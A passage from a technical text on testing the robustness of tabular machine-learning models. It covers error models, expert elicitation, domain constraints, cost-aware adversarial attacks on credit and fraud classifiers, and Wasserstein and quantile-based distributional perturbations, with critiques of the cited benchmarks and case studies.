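The calculation needs care when there are few repeat measurements. Campagner and colleagues give the example of a patient with two white-cell counts at each of three times: 6.76 and 6.75, then 8.55 and 7.19, then 5.46 and 5.44. They calculate a standard deviation for each pair, dividing by the number of measurements, and average the three to get an analytical standard deviation of 0.23. The usual method divides by one less than the number of measurements and averages the variances, which gives a standard deviation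 of 0.56.

Reference databases save others from repeating such studies. For blood tests, the largest are the European Biological Variation Study and the Biological Variation Database. They mainly cover healthy people, so Campagner and colleagues had to estimate the coefficients for COVID-19 themselves, from the daily results of 1,104 patients during hospital stays of up to 31 days. Over a stay that long, a patient's values also change because the illness gets better or worse. Those changes aren't errors, so the diagnosis need not stay the same.

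Instrument specifications are easy to find, but it is easy to mistake the stated accuracy for a standard deviation. If a thermometer is accurate to "±0.5 °C", the standard deviation of its error is 0.29 °C if the figure is a hard limit and every error within it is equally likely, or 0.26 °C if the range holds 95% of Gaussian errors.

A specification may also cover a constant bias, which independent noise can't reproduce. If a hospital buys a new analyser that reads calcium 2% too high, every patient's value rises by about 0.044, a quarter of the spread across patients. Independent noise of that size would raise some values and lower others, so much of its effect on the overall approval or diagnosis rate would cancel out. To test for a bias, the tester has to shift all the rows from one instrument together.

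When data are typed in from documents, auditors can compare a sample of records with the originals to find out how often mistakes happen and what kinds they are. A standard deviation doesn't capture either of these.

### Asking experts

Where nobody has measured the error, the tester has to ask people who know the data. Scher and Trügler say that every application needs such knowledge. Few experts can give a standard deviation for the error in a stated income, but a loan officer may be able to say what size of understatement only one stated income in twenty exceeds, and the same for overstatements. If both answers are $5,000 and the errors are roughly Gaussian, the standard deviation is about $3,000. If the answers differ, the modelled distribution should be asymmetric.

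People tend to give ranges that are too narrow. A tester can check for this by including some questions with known answers. If an expert's 90% ranges contain the right answer only half the time, her other ranges need widening.

Experts may also disagree about the size of an error. Suppose an applicant's income is $4,000 above the lender's threshold. One expert puts the standard deviation of the error at $1,000 and another at $4,000. The flip probability is 0.003% under the first estimate and 15.9% under the second. Averaging the two standard deviations gives a flip probability of 5.5%. Averaging the two flip probabilities, which treats the experts as equally likely to be right, gives 7.9%. If the tester needs a single number, 7.9% is the better figure, because averaging the standard deviations produces an error distribution that neither expert proposed. But a report should give the whole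 range, since the average hides that one expert's estimate implies almost no chance of a flip.

It helps to know what kind of error each expert had in mind before combining their answers. The first may have been thinking of typing mistakes and the second of applicants who exaggerate. Both occur, so in that case the experts don't disagree and there is no reason to average their answers. If the two errors are independent, their variances add, and the combined standard deviation is about $4,100.

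Often the disagreement won't matter, because the model gets the same result, pass or fail, under every expert's figure. When it does matter, measuring the errors may take less effort than further discussion. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, comparing fifty applicants' stated incomes with their payslips would give the standard deviation to within about a quarter, which is much smaller than the gap between these two experts' figures.

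## Restricting changes by domain rules and costs

Experts can often say which changes are possible even when they can't say how likely each one is. A loan officer may not know how often applicants overstate their income by $4,000, but she knows that a date of birth can't change and that total debt is the sum of the separate debts. A domain constraint is a rule, based on such knowledge, that every perturbed row must satisfy. Testers can add these rules to a distance limit or an error model, or replace the distance limit with one based on the cost of making each change.

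### Kinds of domain constraint

An applicant might have a college degree, two dependants, credit card debt of $5,000 and a car loan of $10,000. Her form also lists her total debt, $15,000.

| Kind of rule | Rule for this application | Change it forbids |
|---|---|---|
| Range and type | Dependants are a whole number, zero or more | From 2 dependants to 1.3 |
| Fixed feature | Date of birth stays the same | A birth date two years earlier |
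| One direction only | Education level can only rise | From a degree to high school |
| Relation between features | Total debt equals card debt plus car loan | Card debt of $7,000 with the total still at $15,000 |

Relations can also be inequalities or conditions. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of attacks on tabular models, uses both for phishing links. A hostname can't be longer than the full web address, and an address that contains "http" must contain a slash. For botnet traffic, the benchmark allows an attacker to increase the number of connections but not reduce it.

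The right rules depend on who makes the change. A clerk can mistype the applicant's date of birth, which she can't alter herself, or mistype her card debt and leave the total wrong. Rules about what applicants can change will exclude many of the errors that a test for clerical errors should cover.

### Four ways to enforce the rules

The simplest method is to reject any perturbed row that breaks a rule and draw again. This works for a few loose rules but becomes wasteful when there are many. If each of 31 rules held in 90% of draws, independently of the others, only about 4% of draws would satisfy them all. The method hardly works for rules that require exact sums, because independent noise almost always breaks them.

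Repair changes an invalid row into a valid one. If noise raises the applicant's card debt to $7,000, the tester can raise her total debt to $17,000 or lower her car loan to $8,000. The first repair makes her more indebted, while the second only changes the mix of her debts, so the choice of repair affects what the test measures. Repair can also undo the change that caused the model's error.

A search for counterexamples can instead penalise broken rules while it runs. Simonetto and colleagues use two such searches in sequence. One follows the model's gradient and adds a penalty for violations. The other is a genetic algorithm, which keeps and recombines the candidates that score best on the model's error, the size of the change and the rules broken. A penalty doesn't guarantee a valid result, so they check the rows again at the end.

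The fourth method is to change the raw record and recompute everything derived from it. Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, do this for card fraud at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. For example, if a fraudster lowers the current payment from $100 to $50, the card's total for the past hour falls from $1,200 to $1,150. Keeping the data consistent is much harder when the tester changes derived features directly. To raise a card's count of payments in the past 24 hours from 5 to 12, the tester would have to move other payments into that period, which would alter other totals too.

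Recomputing preserves every relationship that the feature-building code creates, including those nobody has written down as a rule. But it requires that code and the history behind each row, and it can be slow. When changing the time alters which payments belong in a total, Melo and colleagues estimate the new total instead. For busy merchants, they look up the feature's average value at the new hour. For features based on few payments, they train a model to predict the new value.

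### What happens when an attack ignores the rules

TabularBench covers more than 200 trained models and five datasets, each with 7 to 360 rules. Its credit data come from Lending Club, an online lender. Simonetto and colleagues hold fixed 19 features that the lender controls and use nine or ten relations between features (the paper gives both numbers).

The attacks change only loans that were not repaid, since this is the class an attacker would want to escape. The table shows the percentage of these loans that five neural networks classified correctly without an attack and under two attacks. None of the networks was trained against attacks.

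| Network | No attack | Attack that ignores the rules | Attack that uses the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 69.5 | 7.9 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 68.3 | 0.0 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 67.4 | 0.4 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 67.0 | 2.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 66.4 | 53.6 |

The attack that ignores the rules appears to do no harm, probably because of how the benchmark scores invalid rows. When an attack produces an invalid row, the benchmark restores the original row and counts the attack as a failure. If nearly all the rows were invalid, the third column shows that the attack was unsuitable but reveals almost nothing about the networks. The attack that uses the rules reveals a large difference between STG and the other networks.

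Results on the other datasets vary. On the botnet data, the same attack reduced TabNet from 96.1% to zero but left TabTransformer and STG at 95.3%. On the malware data, every network stayed at 93% or above. Simonetto and colleagues conclude that the malware models are robust. But they also describe this dataset, which has 24,222 features, as challenging to attack, so the search may have missed counterexamples.

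Attacking only one class creates another problem, because a model can score perfectly by always predicting that class. One version of TabNet, trained on attacked and synthetic rows, scored 100% on the credit data under both attacks by predicting that nobody would repay. Its overall accuracy was 20%. A tester who looked only at the robustness score would choose this model, though Simonetto and colleagues leave such collapsed models out of their main comparisons.

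### AURORA's discount for unrealistic changes

*Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* presents AURORA, an open-source tool that gives unrealistic changes less weight instead of rejecting them. It checks that each categorical feature has exactly one active category. It can also repair rows after an attack by rounding whole-number features and keeping only the category with the highest value.

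The case study tests a boosted-tree model that detects network intrusions from two numerical features (bytes sent and the longest gap between packets) and two categorical ones (protocol and connection state). The model was right on 99.3% of the 1,000 test rows. HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, changed 81.8% of its predictions, but it put values as high as 247,739 in columns that should hold only 0 or 1. AURORA's discount reduced the 81.8% to 0.12%. With repair, the same attack changed 42.9% of predictions, and AURORA applied no discount. A2PM, an attack that works within ranges and category combinations set by the user, changed 89.2%.

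AURORA combines the results into a robustness score from 0 to 100. One version averages over all the attacks, and the other uses the most effective attack for each measure.

| Attacks used | Average score | Worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that ignore the rules | 83 | 73 |
| Repaired attacks and A2PM | 65 | 13 |

As in TabularBench, the model looks safer under attacks that ignore the rules. If AURORA had counted every invalid row as a real success, the model would have looked more vulnerable than it did under the repaired HopSkipJump attack. Ignoring the rules can therefore bias a test in either direction, depending on how the tester scores invalid rows. Applying the rules during the search avoids both errors.

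The scores have two other limitations. The average includes an attack that never changed a prediction, so adding ineffective attacks makes a model look more robust. The discount applies to only two of the three measures in the score. The third, the relative loss of accuracy, counts invalid rows in full and accounts for nearly all of the drop from 100 to 73.

### How AURORA's threshold depends on the data

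AURORA gives full weight to changes up to a threshold distance,

$$2C+\sum_j|\text{median}(X_j)|,$$

where $C$ is the number of categorical features and $X_j$ holds the original values of numerical feature $j$. Beyond the threshold the weight falls, reaching 10% at twice the threshold. The distance combines the Euclidean distance for numerical features with the number of category columns that differ, so swapping one category for another adds 2.

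The paper doesn't test this threshold on other data, but the formula itself has some problems. The term $2C$ allows a swap in every categorical feature at once. In the case study it equals 4, and the thresholds range from 4.02 to 4.07, so the numerical features contribute almost nothing to them. The repaired HopSkipJump attack had a median distance of 4.0, the same as changing both the protocol and the connection state would give, and it still counted in full. The allowance also covers numerical changes. In a standardised table with ten categorical features, a numerical feature could move 20 standard deviations without a discount if the categories stayed the same.

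The medians cause a different problem, because they measure where a feature's values lie, not how much they vary. If a table's only feature is outdoor temperature, with a median of 10 °C, the threshold is 10. If the same temperatures are in kelvin, the median and the threshold are both 283, although a one-degree change is the same size on both scales. A 50-degree change would get about 1% of its weight in Celsius and full weight in kelvin.

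Standardising the column removes the difference between Celsius and kelvin but also shrinks the threshold. In a symmetrical column the standardised median is zero, so the column adds nothing to the threshold. PiML's skewed column of ten values would add 0.61, although both columns have a standard deviation of 1 after scaling. The case study uses normalised medians without specifying the normalisation method, so the kelvin example applies to the formula as printed.

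AURORA's realism check thus makes its own assumption about the feature distribution, that the size of a feature's typical value shows how far the feature can plausibly move. Replacing the median with a measure of spread, such as the interquartile range, would give the same result in Celsius and kelvin, but it would also bring back the assumptions of spread-based noise.

### Limiting changes by what they cost

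When testing for deliberate manipulation, a tester can consider what a change would cost the person making it. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, argue that this cost matters more than whether the change looks small. A fraudster who can get a $2,000 payment past a detector won't mind that it is much larger than the original $200.

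They add up the cost of each changed feature and allow any valid row $x'$ that satisfies

$$c(x,x')=\sum_i c_i(x_i,x'_i)\le\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is now a budget in dollars. Raising a feature can cost more than lowering it, which a distance limit does not allow.

The table applies their estimated costs to three changes in a loan application. Suppose application times have a standard deviation of 3 hours, half of all applicants own a car, and incomes have a standard deviation of $20,000.

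| Change | Standardised size | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| Apply at 4 p.m. instead of 10 a.m. | 2 | $0.10 |
| Appear to own a car | 2 | $100 |
| Raise income by $40,000 | 2 | $40,000 |

A distance limit would treat these changes as equal, but a budget of $50 allows only the first. Adding a car to the application costs $100 because Kireev and colleagues assume that someone can temporarily transfer ownership to the applicant. They set the cost of raising income at one dollar for each extra dollar.

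The cost of changing a feature doesn't have to be proportional to the size of the change. For external credit scores between 0 and 1, Kireev and colleagues assume that an applicant can pay $10,000 to share the account of someone with a perfect score, which halves the difference between the applicant's score and 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 then costs the same as going from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large.

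How much a person will spend also depends on how much they stand to gain. Kireev and colleagues define utility as the gain minus the cost and consider only attacks whose utility reaches a chosen minimum. Buying a stolen card for $20 makes sense for a fraudulent payment of $200 but not for one of $15.

### What cheap changes can do

Kireev and colleagues tested this approach on card payments, home loans and Twitter accounts, using logistic regression, boosted trees and TabNet. On the payment data, they let the attacker change the device type for $0.10, the email domain for $0.20 and the card type for $20. With a budget of $10, their attack changed an average of 45% of the predictions that had been correct. The attacker couldn't afford to change the card type at that budget, so each successful attack cost at most $0.30. A budget of $30 raised the figure to 57%. They report 68% with no budget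 limit, which is hard to explain because a $30 budget already covers all three changes.

On the home-loan data, the average successful attack gained between $400,000 and $600,000, so costs of $100 or $1,000 hardly restrict anyone. The gains are this large because Kireev and colleagues count the entire loan as profit. This assumption fits a fraudster who will never repay, but an applicant who exaggerates but intends to repay gains much less.

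Retraining models against attackers who seek a profit made them more resistant both to those attackers and to attackers with a fixed budget. Retraining against attackers with a fixed budget was less reliable, and on the home-loan data it sometimes increased the attacker's profit.

A simpler check is to remove the features that people can manipulate and measure how much accuracy the model loses.

| Dataset | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without features the attacker can change |
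|---|---|---|
| Twitter accounts | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| Card payments | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% |

Removing the features from the Twitter model barely reduces its accuracy and ends the problem. The home loan model would do little better than guessing without them, so the lender has to keep them and find out how easily people can exploit them.

### Where the costs come from

Kireev and colleagues took some costs from prices on illegal online markets and made up others for illustration. They admit that their defences depend on estimating the attacker's costs, budget and gains correctly. They note that a defender needs only a lower bound on the costs, since an attacker whose true costs are higher can do less. The bound still has to be reasonably close to the true cost, because a bound near zero allows almost any change.

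Melo and colleagues interviewed fraud experts and set costs, which they describe as illustrative, on a scale where the largest possible combination of changes costs 100. Changing the apparent location costs 4, while switching to a completely different card costs 49. Delaying a payment costs up to 18, in proportion to $\log(|\delta_t|+1)$, where $\delta_t$ is the delay in milliseconds. A delay of one minute therefore costs 9.8, more than half as much as a delay of a week. If the formula used seconds and kept the same maximum, one minute would cost 5.6. A cost can thus depend on an arbitrary choice of unit, just as a distance can.

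A robustness test can rely less on a single budget by reporting the cheapest change that alters each prediction. A lender can then compare that cost with what it thinks applicants would pay. Kireev and colleagues' fast search usually finds the cheapest change or one close to it, but in rare cases its result costs over 100 times as much as necessary, so the costs it reports are upper limits on the true minimum.

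### Objections to domain rules

Rule lists are never complete. For example, AURORA checks each categorical feature separately, so it would accept an impossible row that combines UDP with a TCP connection reset. The paper leaves rules about dependencies between features to future work. Kireev and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing features without obvious dependencies and treating them as independent, but that assumption would rarely hold for loan application data.

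A missing rule is usually less harmful than one that is too strict. Without the rule, the test includes some impossible rows, but an expert who looks at the counterexamples can spot them and add the missing rule. A rule that is too strict excludes possible rows from the test, so any failures on those rows go unnoticed. TabularBench sets the permitted ranges for its credit features to the minimum and maximum in the training data, so, like clipping, it excludes possible values outside the range seen so far.

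Rules can also preserve past practice. Suppose a lender has always required self-employed applicants to provide two years of accounts, and a tester makes this a rule. The test then excludes applicants with one year of accounts, so it won't show how the model would treat them if the lender relaxed the policy. The tester can reduce this risk by recording where each rule comes from and running the test with and without the rules that reflect policy. Arithmetic rules, such as a total equalling the sum of its parts, can stay in both runs.

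The most serious objection is that rules don't show how often a change happens. Applying six hours later and losing a job are both possible, but a list of permitted changes doesn't indicate which matters more. For deliberate manipulation, costs partly indicate which changes are likely, because people are more likely to make changes that are cheap and profitable. Costs don't help with accidents, since typing an extra zero takes no effort and most clerks still rarely do it. To estimate how often accidental errors will flip a prediction, the tester still needs an error model, and can use the rules to remove impossible rows that the model generates.

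## Changing the distribution itself

A recession lowers many applicants' incomes at once. Independent noise can't imitate this, because it raises about as many incomes as it lowers. A distributional perturbation changes the whole distribution of inputs, and the tester checks whether a result, such as the approval rate or the ranking of features by importance, stays the same. This directly varies the feature distribution that a noise test assumes when its settings are chosen.

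### Origins in engineering

The idea comes from engineers who use formulas to predict things like flood heights without knowing the inputs exactly. They give each input a probability distribution, often based on a few measurements or an expert's opinion, and calculate how the output varies. If the input distributions are wrong, the calculated variation will be wrong too.

A perturbed-law index measures how much the output changes when one input's distribution (its "law") changes in a specified way. Suppose a flood wall fails when a Gaussian input is more than three standard deviations above its assumed mean, which has a probability of 0.13%. If the true mean is half a standard deviation higher, an error that would be hard to notice in a small sample, the probability of failure is 0.62%, or 4.6 times as high.

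Engineers also want to know which inputs matter most, and often use Sobol' indices to find out. The first-order index of input $X_k$ is

$$S_k=\frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[f(X)\mid X_k]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}\big(f(X)\big)},$$

the share of the variance of the output $f(X)$ that is due to $X_k$ alone. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, ask whether these shares survive a change in the input distributions. They divide each input's range into intervals and calculate which small changes in probability would move an index fastest. They then reweight the model runs they already have, so the check needs no new runs. This is a big advantage when a single run takes hours.

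An index can change substantially even when the input ranges stay fixed. Suppose the output is the sum of two independent inputs, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so each has an index of 50%. Now suppose the probability of each quarter of both ranges can rise or fall by half. The first input's index rises most, to 69%, when probability moves towards the ends of its range and towards the middle of the second input's range. The opposite change would lower it to 31%, so an engineer couldn't say which input matters more.

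Hart and Gremaud's method has two limitations. It treats the inputs as independent, and statistical precision determines the size of the changes. Hart and Gremaud suggest accepting a change if reweighting raises the standard deviation of the estimated indices by no more than 50%, which keeps the estimates usable but doesn't account for how wrong the original distributions might be.

### The closest distribution that meets a condition

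Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile-constrained Wasserstein projections for robust interpretability of numerical and machine learning models*, show that many of these methods follow the same recipe. The tester states a condition, such as a lower average income, and looks for the distribution that meets it while staying as close as possible to the original:

$$Q=\arg\min_{G}\ D(P,G)\quad\text{subject to }G\text{ meeting the condition},$$

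where $P$ is the original distribution, $Q$ the perturbed one and $D$ a measure of how much two distributions differ. The condition comes from the tester, but $D$ determines everything the condition leaves open.

One common choice for $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a dataset of $n$ rows, each with an original weight of $1/n$, it is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i\log(n\,q_i),$$

where $q_i$ is the new weight of row $i$. It is infinite if the new distribution contains a value that no row has. The tester can therefore only reweight the observed rows.

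The 2-Wasserstein distance measures how far the rows have to move to turn one distribution into the other. It is the square root of the average squared distance between old and new positions, when the rows are moved in the way that makes this average smallest. The new distribution can contain values that nobody has observed.

The two measures can lead to very different distributions. For example, if the mean of PiML's column of 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 40, 40 and 50 has to rise from 14.6 to 20, the closest distribution by Kullback-Leibler divergence keeps the same values and increases the combined weight of the three high ones from 30% to about 43%. The closest by Wasserstein distance adds 5.4 to every value, so a 3 becomes 8.4.

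Whether reweighting or moving the values is more realistic depends on why the mean has risen. If a lender opens a branch where more people have large debts, reweighting describes the change well. If prices rise and everyone borrows more, moving the values is better, though it produces fractions if the column holds counts.

With reweighting, every row is still a real person with a recorded outcome, so the tester can calculate accuracy, assuming that people with the same features behave as before. If the tester changes a row's values instead, nobody knows what the outcome would be. But reweighting can't test a model on values outside the data, and it changes the distribution of other features too. Giving more weight to older people also gives more weight to retired people, so a change in predictions may not be due to age.

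### Stating what experts know as quantiles

Il Idrissi and colleagues write their conditions as quantiles. Experts often state what they know this way, as when a loan officer names an income that only one applicant in twenty exceeds. Bank stress tests and flood studies routinely use quantiles. Unlike a mean, a quantile exists for every distribution, however heavy its tails.

They define two main kinds of change. A quantile shift raises or lowers a chosen quantile, such as the median, within two limits the tester sets. A change of range widens or narrows the interval of possible values while keeping its midpoint. For instance, doubling the width of the range 20 to 50 gives 5 to 65. The tester can combine several conditions and hold some quantiles fixed.

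When they change several features, they keep the copula the same. A copula is the joint distribution of the features' quantiles, and it fully describes how the features depend on each other. For example, it describes how often people in the top tenth for income are also in the top tenth for debt, whatever the amounts.

To preserve the copula, they replace each value of feature $j$ with

$$T_j(x)=F_{Q_j}^{-1}\big(F_{P_j}(x)\big).$$

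The formula replaces each value with the value at the same quantile of the new distribution. If incomes fall, the applicant with the tenth-highest income still ranks tenth, whereas quantile perturbation of single rows shifts these ranks at random. The formula also leaves the copula unchanged, so the squared Wasserstein distance is the sum of the squared distances for the individual features, and the tester can solve for each feature separately.

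Changing a feature's distribution can break arithmetic relationships between features even when the copula is preserved. For example, if the tester raises the quantiles of card debt but not of total debt, people keep their rank in card debt, but their debts no longer add up to the total.

### A fall in the median wage

One example is an economic shock that lowers a country's median monthly wage from $2,000 to $1,800. Economists don't yet have new wage data but want to know whether they can still trust their model.

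The median is $1,800 if half the workers earn that much or less. Everyone below $1,800 already does, so the smallest change that lowers the median to $1,800 is to move the workers between $1,800 and $2,000 down to exactly $1,800 and leave all other wages the same.

To see how odd this is, suppose the logarithms of wages are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5. The table compares three distributions, each with a median of $1,800.

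| Change | Who is affected | Fall in the mean wage |
|---|---|---|
| Closest by Wasserstein distance | The 8% of workers between $1,800 and $2,000 now earn exactly $1,800 | $8 |
| Closest by Kullback-Leibler divergence | Workers below $1,800 count 20% more, the others 14% less | $138 |
| 10% pay cut for everyone | All workers | $227 |

The economists probably meant something like the last line. But the pay cut has a Wasserstein distance of about 257 from the original distribution, compared with 33 for the first line, so the recipe will never select it. If the model uses wages to predict total consumer spending, the first line would make the model look almost unaffected by the shock.

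The first line also leaves nobody earning between $1,800 and $2,000, so the test can't show how the model behaves there. To avoid such gaps, Il Idrissi and colleagues add smoothing, which spreads the change to neighbouring wages. They require the quantile function, which gives the value at each quantile, to be a continuous piecewise polynomial curve that never decreases and passes through every stated quantile.

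Smoothing brings in more assumptions. The tester has to set the lowest and highest values, choose the degree of the polynomials, and decide which other quantiles to hold fixed. Il Idrissi and colleagues call their own choice of degrees arbitrary, although they checked that higher ones made little difference to the fit. An expert who knows only the new median has no opinion on these choices, so it would be sensible to run the test with several reasonable shapes, including a uniform pay cut.

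### Two case studies

The first case study uses 15,390 experiments in which researchers tried to put out burning fuel with sound waves. A neural network uses six features, such as the type of fuel, the distance to the flame and the airflow that the sound creates, to predict whether the fire goes out. It was right on 94.3% of the validation rows.

The network predicted success on every row with airflow above 12.3 metres per second. Il Idrissi and colleagues therefore examined the region around this value by moving the 80% quantile of airflow, originally 12 metres per second, to values between 9.5 and 14.5. They kept the minimum and maximum the same and held the quantiles from 10% to 60% close to their original values.

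The network predicted more successes as airflow increased, and larger shifts changed more predictions. Feature importance stayed about the same. Even tiny changes could flip the prediction for rows with an airflow near 12, while only larger changes did so for rows with an airflow between 7 and 10 or between 13 and 17.

They take this as further support for the network, which seems to overstate the evidence. They had no outcomes for the changed rows, so they couldn't tell which flips were mistakes. Also, the speaker produces the airflow, but the test changed the airflow without changing the sound or distance. Some of the changed rows may therefore be physically impossible, even though the ranks are the same.

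The second case study is a simplified formula for the highest water level of a river in a year. The depth of the water is

$$\left(\frac{Q}{B\,K_s\sqrt{(Z_m-Z_v)/L}}\right)^{3/5},$$

where $Q$ is the flow rate, $B$ the width of the river, $L$ its length, and $Z_m$ and $Z_v$ the upstream and downstream levels. $K_s$ describes the riverbed and is lower for a rougher one. Its original range was 20 to 50, from a very cluttered bed to an earth channel. Il Idrissi and colleagues varied this from half the width (27.5 to 42.5) to twice the width (5 to 65), while also making fixed changes to the distributions of flow rate, length and upstream level.

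The average water level, its standard deviation and the range containing 95% of results hardly changed, but the highest simulated level rose steeply as the input range widened. This is because, in the formula, reducing $K_s$ from 20 to 5 makes the water 2.3 times as deep if everything else stays the same, but very few draws have a $K_s$ that low. An engineer who looked only at averages would call the model robust, but it is not robust for deciding how high to build a flood wall.

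Widening the range also changed how important each input was. The riverbed accounted for more of the variance in water level, and the flow rate and downstream level accounted for less. The order of importance stayed the same, but flow rate and downstream level became almost equally important. Il Idrissi and colleagues conclude that this analysis of importance isn't robust to the changes they made.

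### Moving the average

*Evaluating Black-Box Vulnerabilities with Wasserstein-Constrained Data Perturbations* (Monteiro and Loubes, 2026) uses the same method with conditions on averages instead of quantiles. It proves a general formula for the closest distribution. When the condition is a new mean for one feature, the formula adds the same amount to every value of that feature, as in the ten-value example.

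The method varies a setting $\tau$ from −1 to 1, which moves the feature's mean from its 5% quantile to its 95% quantile in 21 steps. At each step it records the share of rows the model classifies as positive. If that share changes steeply with $\tau$, the model depends heavily on the feature.

Gradient boosting, decision tree, linear discriminant analysis and naive Bayes models trained on the Adult census data (48,842 people, 37 features) predicted whether someone earns more than $50,000. The share of predicted high earners increased with years of education, and with average age until about 50. The naive Bayes model was most sensitive to capital gains. In a separate check, shifting age or education changed nearly 10% of predictions.

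They also tested a network that classifies photographs of clothing. Making all the images brighter changed almost 20% of its predictions, while making them darker had little effect. Brightness suits this method because a change in lighting can make a whole set of images brighter.

Adding a constant is much less realistic for census data. If the average age is 39 and the 95% quantile is 63, everyone becomes 24 years older at $\tau=1$, so an 80-year-old becomes 104. Most people in the Adult data have no capital gains. Raising the average gives all of them the same positive gain, and lowering it makes their gains negative, although the column records only gains. The naive Bayes result may therefore show how the model treats an unrealistic population in which everyone has capital gains.

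Monteiro and Loubes also compared their method with a Kullback-Leibler projection, using a boosted-tree model on the same data. With reweighting, the share of predicted high earners kept rising with average age. When they moved the ages instead, the share peaked around middle age, which they consider more realistic. Reweighting also had larger effects overall. Part of the difference probably comes from the other features, since reweighting towards older people also changes the mix of jobs and marital statuses, while moving ages leaves these unchanged. The two curves measure the effects of different changes to the data, so neither is wrong.

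Shifting an average can also make a biased model look fair. Monteiro and Loubes calculated the share of women a model predicted would be high earners, divided by the share of men. A ratio of 1 would mean equal treatment by this measure. Raising everyone's capital gains moved the ratio closer to 1 without any change to the model. A company could exploit this by choosing favourable audit data, so auditors should check where the data come from.

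They warn that their analysis would not work properly for models that require standardised features. If the software recalculates the mean after the shift, standardisation removes the shift and the model receives the same inputs as before. A tester can avoid this by keeping the original mean and standard deviation, as a live system would normally do with new data.

### The smallest change that causes a stated loss

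*Stability Evaluation via Distributional Perturbation Analysis* (Blanchet, Cui and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's stability as the size of the smallest distributional change that raises its average loss to a chosen level $r$. The tester sets $r$ instead of specifying the distributional change, and a larger minimum change means a more stable model.

The change can both move rows and reweight them. The criterion is the minimum of

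$$E\big[\theta_1 W\lVert X-\hat X\rVert^2+\theta_2\,(W\log W-W+1)\big]$$

subject to $E[W]=1$ and $E[W\,\ell]\ge r$. Here $\hat X$ is a row's original features, $X$ its new features, $W$ its new weight relative to the original, and $\ell$ the model's loss on the new row. The settings $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the prices of moving and reweighting. If $\theta_1$ is infinite, only reweighting is possible, and if $\theta_2$ is infinite, only moving is. The label always stays the same.

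Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 rows, and the tester wants to know how much the data distribution must change to raise the error rate from 10% to 30%. Another 200 rows are 0.5 from the decision boundary, and the rest are too far away to be worth moving. The table uses $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=0.25$, the values that Blanchet and colleagues use in some of their experiments.

| Permitted change | Cheapest way to reach 30% | Cost |
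|---|---|---|
| Reweighting only | The 100 wrong rows count three times as much | 0.038 |
| Moving only | 200 rows cross the boundary | 0.050 |
| Both | The wrong rows count 2.3 times as much and about 80 rows cross the boundary | 0.035 |

The first line depends only on the original error rate, so any model with 10% errors would get the same score, whatever kind of mistakes it makes. When the loss is the error rate, a test that permits only reweighting gives no more information than accuracy does. The distance to the boundary starts to matter once the test also allows rows to move.

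Blanchet and colleagues tested small neural networks on three tasks: predicting income and public health insurance for people in California, and predicting deaths among 6,882 COVID-19 patients in Brazil. For each task they trained one network normally, one on rows altered to cause errors (adversarial training) and one with extra weight on rows with a high loss (tilted training). On the income data, adversarial and tilted training both produced more stable networks than normal training. In all three tasks, adversarial training did better when altering rows carried a small penalty, and tilted training did better when reweighting them did.

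The two networks' stability ranking can reverse when the tester changes the penalty for moving relative to the penalty for reweighting. A tester who doesn't know which kind of change to expect therefore can't call either network more stable without qualification.

The income comparison used an extreme level of damage, however, with an average cross-entropy loss of 3.0. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. A model that always assigns it 50% has a loss of 0.69, while a loss of 3.0 corresponds to a probability of about 5%. The test therefore measures how much the data must change before the network is, on average, confidently wrong. A lender would care about much smaller losses, and the networks might rank differently there.

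### Testing one feature at a time

Blanchet and colleagues also calculate the criterion for individual features by letting only that feature change. With the target set at a 40% error rate, logistic regression was less sensitive to its features than a neural network on the income data, although their accuracy was almost the same (82% and 83%). On the insurance data, logistic regression was more sensitive.

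On both datasets, the column recording whether someone is American Indian was among the most sensitive features. The neural network's accuracy on the income data was 82% overall but 72% for the worst-performing racial group. Adversarial training that altered only this column improved that group's accuracy more than altering all the racial columns did. In the COVID-19 data, both models were very sensitive to age. Training a separate logistic regression for each age group clearly improved predictions for patients under 40 and those 70 or over, as measured by a score that weights deaths and survivals equally.

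These examples suggest that the criterion can identify real weaknesses. But a feature's rank also depends on how the tester scales it. In an unstandardised column of zeros and ones, changing a 0 to a 1 has a cost of $\theta_1$. If the column is standardised, the cost of the same change is about $101\,\theta_1$ when 1% of people have a 1, and $4\,\theta_1$ when half do. Standardisation therefore makes a model look much less sensitive to membership of a small group.

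### Assumptions about scale and dependence

Scale matters most when a test adds up changes in several features. In the stability criterion, changing an income by $1,000 adds a million to the squared distance if incomes are in dollars, but 1 if they are in thousands of dollars. Changing an age by one year adds 1 in either case. The search would therefore hardly change incomes recorded in dollars, and the model would look insensitive to income.

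Even with a single feature, changing the whole distribution requires the tester to choose between absolute and relative changes, as raw noise does. If the average wage must fall by $200, the closest distribution by Wasserstein distance takes $200 from everyone. If the tester works with log wages and lowers their average by 0.105, everyone loses 10%. A $1,000 wage falls by $200 in the first case and $100 in the second.

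The quantile method also assumes that the dependence structure stays the same. A crisis can change this structure, just as it can change incomes or debts. Suppose two risk factors, such as unstable income and high debt, have a Gaussian copula with a correlation of 0.2. About 1.7% of applicants are then in the worst tenth for both. If the correlation rises to 0.8, the share rises to 5.6%, even though neither marginal distribution has changed. A test that preserves the copula cannot simulate this change.

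Il Idrissi and colleagues leave rules for changing the dependence structure to future work. Monteiro and Loubes derive a formula for one such change, a condition on the average product of two features, but don't test it on data. Either way, someone has to specify how much the dependence might change. Experts find this harder than naming a median, and the number of feature pairs grows quickly with the number of features. If the lender's records go back far enough, a practical alternative is to take the dependence structure from a past crisis and run the test with both the normal and the crisis structure.

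## Whether the assumed distribution changes the verdict

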